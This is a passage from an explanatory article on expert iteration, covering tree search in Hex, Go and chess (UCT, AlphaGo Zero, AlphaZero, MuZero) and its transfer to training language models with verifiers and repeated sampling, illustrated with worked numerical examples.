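# Expert iteration in game-playing agents and its transfer to language models

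## Policies, search and language models

Expert iteration is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its actions. Researchers first applied it to board games such as Hex and Go, where a neural network learned to play by imitating a slow search. Later they applied it to language models that solve mathematics problems, write code and prove theorems. One small board position is enough to introduce most of the ideas behind the method.

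### Policy and value

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom edge, White by connecting left to right, and a finished game always has exactly one winner. Serious play needs a large board, but three rows of three will do here. Suppose each side has two stones down, it is Black's turn, and five cells (the dots) are empty:

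```
.   B   .
  W   .   W
    .   B   .
```

The centre decides everything. A stone there joins either player's two stones into a winning chain, and the corners change nothing.

In reinforcement learning terms, a position is a state, a move is an action, and the final score is the reward (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A beginner who moves at random follows the uniform policy, which gives each of the five cells probability 1/5.

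The value of a state, V(s), is the expected final result if play continues from s under a given policy. Similarly, Q(s, a) is the expected result of taking action a in s and then following the policy. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which introduced expert iteration, uses these definitions.

A win for Black counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and both sides play at random. Taking the centre wins at once, so its Q is 1. After a corner move, four cells remain with White to play, and White gets the centre half the time, so each corner has a Q of 0.5. The value of the position is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

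That number depends on the players' policies as well as the position of the stones. If White always takes the centre when it is free, every corner has a Q of 0, and a Black player who moves at random wins one game in five. If Black switches to a policy that always takes the centre, the value rises to 1 whatever White does. A change to a policy with a higher expected result is called a policy improvement.

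### Learning from an expert and learning from results

In imitation learning, an apprentice improves its policy by learning to reproduce an expert's choices. The apprentice is usually a neural network, because a table of every position in a real game would be too large to store, and a network can generalise to positions it has not seen. The simplest training data are pairs of a position s and the expert's move a\*, and training reduces the loss −log π(a\*|s). In the Hex position, the expert's move is the centre. An apprentice with a uniform policy gives this move probability 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. When training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

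Anthony and colleagues also describe an alternative target, the expert's Q value for each action. This target weights errors by how much they affect the outcome of the game. Confusing two corners is harmless but confusing a corner with the centre loses the game, so a network that predicts Q values can use its limited accuracy to avoid the second kind of mistake. With either target, the apprentice needs an expert, and copying can make it only about as strong as that expert.

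A policy gradient method needs no expert. It plays, looks at the result, and changes the network's parameters so that actions followed by good results become more probable. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard form, which for a single decision reads

∇J = E[ (R − b) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

Here J is the expected reward, R is the reward received, and b is a baseline, often an estimate of the average reward. ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update and can make the updates much less noisy.

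Some noise always remains. For example, b could be 0.6, the value of the Hex position under random play. If Black opens in a corner, White fails to take the centre and Black then wins, the update has weight +0.4 and makes the useless corner move more probable. If Black loses instead, the weight is −0.6. Over many corner openings the weight averages −0.1, which correctly makes the move less probable. The credit assignment problem is to work out which steps were responsible for a final result, and Plaat notes that the final reward becomes a less reliable guide as more steps separate it from the action.

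Two policy gradient methods are common in training language models. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how much one update can improve the training objective by changing the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it does not need a separate network to estimate values.

### Monte Carlo tree search

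A program can also find a better move by computing for longer before it plays. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For every move a it has tried in a state s, it keeps a running visit count n(s, a) and a running sum r(s, a) of the results that followed. It builds the tree through repeated simulations, each with four steps.

1. Select. Starting from the root, the search follows the move with the highest score at each position, until it reaches a move that leads out of the tree.
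2. Expand. It adds the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. It estimates how good the new position is. Plain MCTS does this with a playout, a game of random moves to the end.
4. Pass back. It adds the result to r, and 1 to n, for every move on the path back to the root.

The score in the first step has to settle a conflict between returning to moves that have done well and trying moves about which little is known. Gamblers at a row of slot machines with unknown payouts face the same conflict, and in 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every position in the tree as such a row, with one machine per move. Their rule, UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

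UCT(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c √( ln n(s) / n(s, a) )

where n(s) is the number of visits to the position itself. The first term is the average result so far. The second is a bonus for neglected moves: it shrinks each time the search tries the move and creeps up while the search is busy elsewhere. The constant c sets how much the bonus weighs, and a move without any visits goes first.

With c = 1, one run of 20 simulations on the Hex position can leave these totals at the root:

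| Black's move | Wins / visits | Average | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| Upper right | 2 / 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| Upper left | 1 / 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Lower right | 1 / 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Lower left | 0 / 2 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The next simulation goes to the centre. The lower left corner has twice the centre's bonus because it has had a quarter of the visits, but the larger bonus does not yet make up for its poorer results.

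When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average. Plaat explains that a high average may come from a few lucky playouts, whereas a move collects many visits only if it keeps doing well. He says a typical search runs 1,000 to 10,000 simulations, and Anthony and colleagues used 10,000 per move in Hex.

The tree matters because it includes the opponent's choices. At positions where White is to move, the same rule applies, using White's wins instead of Black's. With random playouts alone, the estimated chance of winning from each corner would stay at 50 per cent. In the tree, White's totals soon become highest for the centre reply, so later simulations follow it and the corner's average falls towards 0, its true value against good play.

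Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for decision problems of limited length, the probability that UCT chooses a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. In their experiments on artificial game trees, UCT converged on the correct move after about as many evaluations as alpha-beta search, the classical method of chess programs, while random sampling without a tree levelled off at a substantial error rate.

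Go programs using plain MCTS reached strong amateur level and then stalled. The next advance came from using neural networks for part of the move selection and position evaluation, as in AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero.

### A language model as a policy

A language model reads a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. That already makes it a policy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out: the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

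π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each transition from one state to the next only appends the chosen text to the existing text. No opponent replies, and a program can return to any earlier point and continue with different text. The reward usually comes once, at the end.

An action can also be longer than a single token. Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left when 5 eggs from 3 boxes of 12 break, and it writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 5 = 31", then "Answer: 31". One can divide this text into actions of different sizes.

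| Size of action | Example | State before the action | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "36" | The question and all tokens so far | Append one token |
| Line of reasoning | "36 − 5 = 31" | The question and all earlier lines | Append one line |
| Whole answer | All three lines | The question alone | Append the answer and stop |

*CPGD* (2025) presents the token and the whole answer as the two usual choices of unit. The step, which falls between them, is less clearly defined. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) defines a step as a coherent piece of text, such as a sentence or a paragraph. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Havrilla, Du and colleagues concede that a step has no clear general definition, and they end each step where a sentence ends or a new line begins.

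The size of an action determines whether a search has intermediate states to work with. If each action is a token or a line, it does, and the value of each state is the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. That chance is high after "3 × 12 = 36" and close to zero after "3 × 12 = 32", unless the model tends to notice its own mistakes. If the whole answer is one action, there are no intermediate states, and the tree consists of the question at the root and a huge number of possible answers as leaves, each with a reward.

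Small actions, such as single tokens, create a different problem because there are so many to choose from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, whereas Plaat gives 10¹⁷⁰ for the positions of Go. Plain UCT tries every first token once before repeating any, so a search of 10,000 simulations would end before it had tried them all.

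When a model browses the web or runs programs, the next state includes more than the model's own output appended to the earlier text. Some of the new text comes from outside, and the model cannot fully predict it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) therefore treats a complete turn of the model as the action here, and the transition as random.

### Checking answers and measuring strength

The rules of Hex determine who has won, but text needs a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer or proof counts as correct. A verifier may be a proof checker, a set of tests for computer code, a comparison with a known final answer, or a second model that has learned to judge. Some verifiers make mistakes, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by the probability that it accepts a correct answer and the probability that it accepts a wrong one. For a perfect verifier,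 these are 1 and 0.

Because a language model answers differently each time, researchers often count success over several attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 this gives 5 per cent for one sample, 40 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred.

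In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that substituting a measured success rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. The paper corrects this by drawing N samples, counting the C correct ones, and calculating how often k samples picked from those N *without replacement* would all be wrong. With 2 correct out of 10, the simple formula gives a pass@3 of 0.49 and the corrected estimate is 0.53. The correction needs at least k samples.

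Coverage is the share of problems for which a model produces at least one correct answer within a given number of samples, or pass@k averaged over a set of problems. It can distinguish between models with the same single-sample score. For example, one model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50 per cent with one sample, but with ten samples the first reaches 99.9 per cent and the second stays at 50.

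High coverage is useful only if one can tell which samples are correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples from a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for each of 128 competition-style mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 samples to 98.4 per cent at 10,000. They tried two methods of picking a final answer without the answer key, majority voting and a learned judge. Over the same range, these improved at best from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

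The Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, is the usual measure of a game player's strength. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players rated in the same pool. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. The expected score is 0.50 for equally rated players, 0.64 for a player rated 100 points higher, and 0.76 for one rated 200 points higher. In a game without draws, such as Hex, the expected score is the probability of winning.

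### Expert iteration

Expert iteration trains an apprentice network to imitate an expert. The expert is a slower procedure that uses the apprentice network to make better choices than the network makes alone. After each round of training, the improved network replaces the old one in the expert, and the expert's stronger choices become the next training targets.

In Hex, Go and chess, the expert is a tree search. In most versions for language models, including Havrilla and colleagues', the expert is the model's own repeated samples with the incorrect ones removed. What is lost when sampling and a filter replace the tree search, and what else can serve the same function?

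## Tree search as the expert in Hex and Go

Anthony and colleagues present expert iteration as a short loop. In words, it reads:

```
1  apprentice₀ = an initial network
2  expert₀     = tree search guided by apprentice₀
3  for i = 1, 2, 3, …
4      positions   = a sample from self-play games of apprenticeᵢ₋₁
5      data        = each position, with the result of searching it with expertᵢ₋₁
6      apprenticeᵢ = a network trained to predict those results
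7      expertᵢ     = tree search guided by apprenticeᵢ
```

Self-play, in line 4, means that one network plays both sides. It needs little computation because each move takes a single evaluation of the network. Line 5 takes most of the running time. In Hex, a search of 10,000 simulations took 0.3 seconds, so searching 243,000 positions, enough for one of the paper's datasets, would take one machine about 20 hours. The searches are independent, so many machines can share them. Line 6 is ordinary imitation learning. Line 7 needs no training because it only puts the new network into the existing search program.

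The search finds strong moves for one position at a time. The network must generalize from these moves to positions that no search has examined, including positions deep inside the next round's trees. The gain from a round depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, which limits what there is to learn, and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which deals with training on a small budget, warns that low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's first choice may yield many positions but little new information.

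### Why the apprentice chooses the positions

The reason for letting the weaker player decide which positions to study comes from DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

Suppose an apprentice trains only on positions from the expert's games and errs there with probability ε per move. After its first mistake in its own game, it may face a position the expert would never have reached. Its error rate there can be much higher, so one mistake leads to others. Over T moves, the expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as T²ε. For ε = 0.01 and T = 40, that is up to 16 mistakes, whereas a constant error rate would give 0.4.

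DAgger trains a first apprentice on a dataset of the expert's own play. It then lets the apprentice act, records the states that come up, and labels each with the action the expert would have taken. It adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, retrains on the whole set, and repeats. For a policy with error rate ε on the states *it* visits, Ross and colleagues bound the extra loss at uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can usually repair a mistake within a few moves, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

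The method needs an expert that can choose a good action in any state, however unusual. A search program can do this much more easily than a human teacher can. In one experiment with the method, the expert was a near-optimal planner for the video game Super Mario Bros.

Expert iteration rebuilds its expert in line 7 of the algorithm, whereas DAgger keeps the same expert throughout. Without that line, the online version of expert iteration would be DAgger. The online version also trains on data from earlier rounds, while the batch version trains each new apprentice only on the latest positions. Because the online version reuses old data, it needs fewer new searches per round and can improve the expert more often.

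Anthony and colleagues compared one batch and two online versions of expert iteration in Hex. The batch version ran three rounds of 243,000 searches each. One online version added 24,300 searches per round and trained on the most recent 243,000. The other trained on all its data and enlarged the dataset by 10 per cent per round. Both online versions were much stronger than the batch version, and the one that kept all its data seemed slightly stronger than the other, even though its oldest training targets came from weaker experts.

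### One move or all the visits

Line 5 leaves open what exactly the apprentice should predict. The simplest target is the move a\* that the search visited most often, with the imitation loss from earlier, −log π(a\*|s). The alternative is the whole distribution of visits at the root, with the loss

L = −Σₐ [ n(s, a) / n(s) ] log π(a|s)

In the earlier 3×3 Hex example with 20 simulations, the chosen-move target is 1 for the centre and 0 for each corner. The visit target is 0.40 for the centre and 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 for the corners. After 10,000 simulations, nearly all visits would be to the centre, so the two targets would be almost the same. They stay far apart only where the search finds several moves about equally good.

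That difference determines which errors training penalises. Suppose a network gives probability 0.1 to the most visited move and 0.9 to another. The table shows how far its loss exceeds the lowest possible value in two cases.

| Visits to the two moves | Excess loss, chosen move | Excess loss, all visits |
|---|---|---|
| 5,100 and 4,900 | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| 9,900 and 100 | 2.30 | 2.22 |

Training on the visit target penalizes a network about a quarter as much for confusing two nearly equal moves as for preferring a move that the search rarely visited, whereas the chosen-move target penalizes both errors equally. Like Q values, visit targets therefore direct a network's limited accuracy to the positions where the choice of move matters.

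Anthony and colleagues trained one network on each target, using 100,000 searched positions. The network trained on the chosen-move target failed to predict the search's preferred move in 47.0 per cent of positions, and the one trained on the visit target failed in 47.7 per cent. Yet the visit-target network was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.57 against the other. The researchers suggest that its errors were less serious. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not measure how serious individual errors were.

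The visit target also helps the next search. That search will use the network's probabilities for all the moves, and the visit target trains the network to rank even the moves that the current expert did not choose.

### Rebuilding the expert in Hex

All the Hex experiments used a 9×9 board. The first expert was plain MCTS, without a network. To keep the training positions independent, Anthony and colleagues took only one position from each game. After the first 100,000 positions, they added three more batches using DAgger, with the apprentice choosing the positions, and gained 120 Elo. The resulting network, which does no search, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned to imitate.

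The apprentice has caught up with its expert, so expert iteration now puts the network into the search by adding a bonus to the UCT score of each move:

UCT(s, a) + w · π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

They set w to 100. A move that the network gives probability 0.5 therefore starts with a bonus of 50, far above any average result, which cannot exceed 1. The bonus falls to 0.5 after 99 visits and to 0.05 after 999, so the search follows the network at first and then relies increasingly on the results of its simulations.

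The search with the network won 97 per cent of its games against the plain search, a gain of about 600 Elo points. Evaluating the network halved the search speed, so plain search could run twice as many simulations in the same time. Doubling its simulations gained plain search only about 40 Elo points, or a 56 per cent win rate against the original version.

Anthony and colleagues next compared the full loop with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method like the one used to improve the original AlphaGo's network. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained network, and each ran five times. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner, improved in every round and varied little between runs. They attribute this stability to the search, which examines several replies to each move and so does not tailor its play to the current opponent. However, the comparison measured time in network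 evaluations, so it excluded the computation for the random playouts that the search still used.

In later runs the network also learned to predict the winner. Training this value output takes more than 100,000 independent games. Generating that many games between experts would have taken too much computation, so the training data came from games between apprentices. The search then evaluated each new position in the tree by averaging the network's prediction with the result of a playout. This produced a clearly better expert and soon a better apprentice. Apprentices from late in training, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts.

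The final test was against MoHex 1.0, a program from the family that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-made theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves. At 10,000 simulations each, the search from expert iteration won 75.3 per cent of games. It won 59.3 per cent when MoHex had 100,000 simulations, and 55.6 per cent when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as the search took. MoHex 2.0, which was unavailable for testing, was about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on an 11×11 board, so the result does not show that the expert iteration program was the best in the world.

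Four years later, Jones (2021) trained an AlphaZero-style program to near-perfect play on the 9×9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*).

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training it took about 100,000 times as much computation as training the Hex program.

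A single network with weights θ has two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The second, v, predicts the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At every position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

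Here Q is the average result so far, N counts visits, P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. Plain UCT gives every neglected move the same kind of bonus, but in this formula the network's probability multiplies the bonus. If a position has had 400 visits, an untried move with P = 0.3 has a bonus of 6c, while one with P = 0.001 has a bonus of 0.02c. When the search reaches a new position, it evaluates the position once with the network, instead of playing the game out, and passes the value v back up the tree.

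Under this rule, the search may never try a good move if the network gives it almost no probability. The visit target for that move will then be zero, and the next network will again give it almost no probability. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise η into the network's probabilities p at the root, using P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of its weight on a few random moves. The search can still reject these moves after examining them. The Hex program did without such noise because its UCT formula tries every root move at least once.

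In self-play, the search chooses the moves for both sides, with 1,600 simulations or about 0.4 seconds per move. For the first 30 moves of a game the program samples moves in proportion to their visits, which makes the games varied, and after that it plays the most visited move. It stores each position with the search probabilities π and the eventual winner z, and then trains the network to reduce

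l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second is the loss on the search probabilities, which are the same kind of target as the visit counts in Hex. The third limits overfitting by discouraging large weights. Its constant c (0.0001) is unrelated to the constant in the search.

So the training positions come from the expert's games, whereas in line 4 of the Hex version they come from the apprentice's. This requires a search for every move, but it trains the value output on the results of much better play. Before a new network could generate data, it had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games, played with search, against the best network so far.

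The first run produced 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professional players' moves more accurately (54.3 per cent against 49.0 per cent), but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day. Human players were a good expert at the start, but they did not get stronger as the network improved.

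### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the changes mostly removed features specific to Go. The value output predicts an expected result, so that draws count. The program no longer adds rotated and reflected boards to its data. It also drops the 55 per cent test and instead updates one network continuously, generating games with the latest weights. Each search takes 800 simulations, and the amount of root noise depends on the typical number of legal moves.

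In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The approach is still near the top of computer chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Stockfish now also evaluates positions with a neural network. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, with a newer type of network, has finished ahead of Stockfish and the other entrants in several elite tournaments.

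AlphaZero's search still needs the rules of the game to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), uses a learned model for all three. One function is trained to turn the real position into a list of numbers, a second to turn that list and a move into a new list, and a third to predict policy and value from any such list. The lists only have to lead to correct predictions of the search policy, the rewards and the result over the next few moves, so they need not describe a board.

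MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. For the Atari game Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same size without search, using a standard Q-learning method. This network learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. They suspect this is because search provides a better training signal.

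### How much of the search the network absorbs

If training worked perfectly, the apprentice would play as well as the expert and the search would be unnecessary. Silver and colleagues measured the remaining gap after a second, 40-day run of AlphaGo Zero with a larger network and 29 million games. The network alone, playing its most probable move, had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. Taken literally, this gap of 2,130 Elo means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with search.

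The network had still learned a good deal. It started from random play and, without any lookahead, came within 89 rating points of AlphaGo Fan, the search program that beat the European champion in 2015 using 176 graphics processors. The expert also improves as the network does. In Hex, the network caught up with plain search, but the search pulled ahead again once it used that network. In Go, the rating games allowed five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 in training, so the measured gap is between the network and a stronger expert than the one it had imitated.

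*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) provides similar measurements for chess:

| Program | Network's policy alone | With search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |

The smaller rating gaps in chess do not prove that a network learns more from search there than in Go, because the two games' ratings come from different pools and the many draws in high-level chess compress its scale. Still, a chess network can play at grandmaster level from its policy alone, as does the Leela network studied in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

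Jones found that in Hex, a player trained with ten times as much computation could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search during play, until it needed no search at all. On a small board, then, search during play is largely a substitute for further training. In Atari games, MuZero's network also played well without search, and using more than about 100 simulations per move brought no further gain. Schrittwieser and colleagues think errors in the learned model may explain why search helped much less in Atari than in Go.

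The skills a network learns from search may also be tied to familiar patterns. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added tactical rules to the search during training, which steered it towards forced moves such as blocking an opponent who is about to complete five in a row in Gomoku. They then switched the rules off and counted how often the program still found a necessary defence, using ordinary search with 32 simulations. The rate was 26.3 per cent in Gomoku and 33.8 per cent in Go, compared with 13.8 and 0.6 per cent for programs trained without the rules. With the rules on, it was close to 100 per cent, which the rules guarantee. In a separate test, the gain was 17.3 percentage points on the kinds of position that had come up in training and only 1.3 points on new kinds. The programs were weak and the training runs short, so the results are better evidence of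 how learning from search generalises than of the limits of a long run.

The training target may account for part of the gap. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player who will not search afterwards. A sharp attacking move may be right only if the player can calculate what follows. The training positions also come from games played with search, so they differ from the positions the network reaches without it, which is the problem Ross and colleagues described. The paper proposes continuing to train the network on the results of games it plays without search. Neither mismatch mattered as much for AlphaGo Zero, because its network was used to guide a search.

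### What games supply

The loop depends on four things that come from the game and not from the algorithm:

1. *Exact rules.* The search has to know which moves are legal and which position follows from each. MuZero can learn this for use inside the tree, but the real game still provides the experience it learns from, and the list of legal moves at the root.
2. *Positions one can return to.* All 1,600 simulations for a move start from the same position, which is what allows the search to compare alternatives. A program can also come back much later: one version of MuZero searches old positions again with its newest network, to replace outdated targets with better ones.
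3. *An exact result.* When a game ends, the rules determine the winner, and every position in the game receives a correct z without any human judgement. Even in Go this took some care. Under the scoring rules that people use, the result is not well defined if play stops before the territories have clear borders, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a stricter set, the Tromp-Taylor rules.
4. *An opponent of matching strength.* A beginner who only played AlphaGo Lee would lose every game, and z would be −1 whatever the beginner tried. In self-play the opponent is exactly as strong as the learner and improves at the same rate, so wins and losses both keep occurring and the results stay informative. An equal opponent is not necessarily a varied one, however, and strong Go programs have kept weaknesses that their own self-play did not expose.

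## Why the search result is better than the network that guided it

Expert iteration works only if the search chooses better moves than the network inside it would choose alone. It is not obvious why the search would do better, because in AlphaGo Zero the same network supplies both the candidate moves and the evaluations of new positions. The search adds only computation, by applying the network to many later positions and combining the results.

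### Improvement and sharpening

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give the standard definition. An operation that turns a policy π into a policy π′ is a policy improvement if

V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s

with a strict inequality in at least one state, unless π is already optimal. A simpler test looks at one move at a time:

Σₐ π′(a|s) Q^π(s, a) ≥ Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s, a)

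The right-hand side is the value of s under the old policy. The left-hand side is the expected result of choosing one move with the new policy and all later moves with the old one. If the inequality holds in every state, the new policy is at least as good as the old. This is the policy improvement theorem, and it requires exact Q values. The inequality means that using the new policy for only the first move does not lower the expected result. The same is true when the new policy also chooses the second move, then the third, and so on until it chooses every move.

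Sharpening a policy means raising the probability of the moves that were already most likely. It doesn't use values, so it can make the policy better or worse. Suppose a position has three legal moves, the network gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the true chances of winning after them are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The expected result is 0.47. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, which lowers the expected result to 0.42. If the chances of winning had been 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the same sharpening would have raised the expected result from 0.77 to 0.86. Sharpening helps when the network already ranks the moves correctly, but it cannot change the ranking.

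### What the visit counts optimise

AlphaZero's designers wrote its move selection formula by hand. Three years later, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the resulting visit counts approximate the solution of a well-defined problem: find the policy y that maximises

q·y − λ KL(π, y)

π is the prior, the network's probabilities before the search, and q contains the search's value for each move. The first term, q·y, is the expected result of y according to those values. The second term penalises departures from the prior. KL(π, y) is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/y(a)) over all moves. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as y takes probability away from moves that π favours. λ scales the penalty.

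The link to the search comes from that selection formula, q(a) + c π(a) √N / (1 + n(a)), with N visits in total and n(a) to the move. Let y(a) be the move's share of the visits, roughly n(a)/N. The score is then about

q(a) + λ π(a)/y(a), with λ ≈ c/√N

This is also the rate at which the objective rises as y(a) increases, so each simulation goes to the move where an extra visit helps the objective most. The visit raises that move's share and lowers its bonus, and over time the scores of all the moves draw together. As Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, point out, the exact solution is the policy that makes all the scores equal. If α is the common score, then

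y(a) = λ π(a) / (α − q(a))

The value of α is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a program can find it numerically in a few steps. For the three moves above, assume that the search has found their true values and that λ = 0.2. Then α ≈ 0.9311:

| Move | Prior π | Search value q | λπ / (α − q) | New policy y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.14 / 0.5311 | 0.264 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 / 0.4311 | 0.093 |
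| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 / 0.0311 | 0.643 |

The expected result rises from 0.47 to 0.73, and the move that was least likely becomes the most likely.

The penalty weakens as the search continues. In the selection formula the bonus grows with √N while the visits themselves grow with N, which leaves λ shrinking roughly as 1/√N. With c = 2 and the search values held fixed, the same position gives:

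| Simulations | λ | New policy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.46, 0.16, 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.26, 0.09, 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.14, 0.05, 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.96 | 0.88 |

This rate is sensible because the error in an average of N independent results also falls as 1/√N, so the prior's influence shrinks about as fast as the noise in the search values. Simulations in a tree are not independent, so the argument is only approximate.

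Visit counts are whole numbers, so with few simulations each move's share of the visits can be far from the exact solution. If the solution stays fixed during the search, Grill and colleagues prove that no share is off by more than (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. For three moves and 100 simulations, the limit is 0.02. For the 362 moves of Go, it is 0.18 with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations and 0.96 with 16 simulations, close to the largest possible error of 1.

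Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with the exact y in a small version of MuZero. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, the change helped a lot with 5 simulations per move and much less with about 24 or more. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using y as the training target. With 50, most of it came from using y to choose moves inside the tree, where the deeper positions still have few visits.

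### Better values from further down the tree

The formula for y takes the search values as given, but much of the benefit of a tree comes from how the tree produces those values. A one-player game from Frankston and Howard illustrates this. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left scores −3 and right scores 2. The network starts with a uniform policy.

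Under that policy, going right at the start is worth (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5, so an improvement based on the policy's own Q values would favour left. Frankston and Howard's search first improves the policy at the second choice, where the probability of choosing the score of 2 rises to 0.996. This raises the value of going right at the start to 1.98. With 1,003 simulations in total, the final policy goes right 98.4 per cent of the time, because the search evaluates the first move using the improved policy for the second choice.

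Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search*, prove a general version of this for a related kind of search. Given exact rules and exact values for the network's policy, each additional move of lookahead produces a strictly better policy, as long as there is something left to improve. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this guarantee holds if the values at the edge of the tree are those of an actual policy, but not if they are arbitrary estimates. AlphaZero's value network only approximates the value of a policy, so its search has no such guarantee.

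### When the values are wrong

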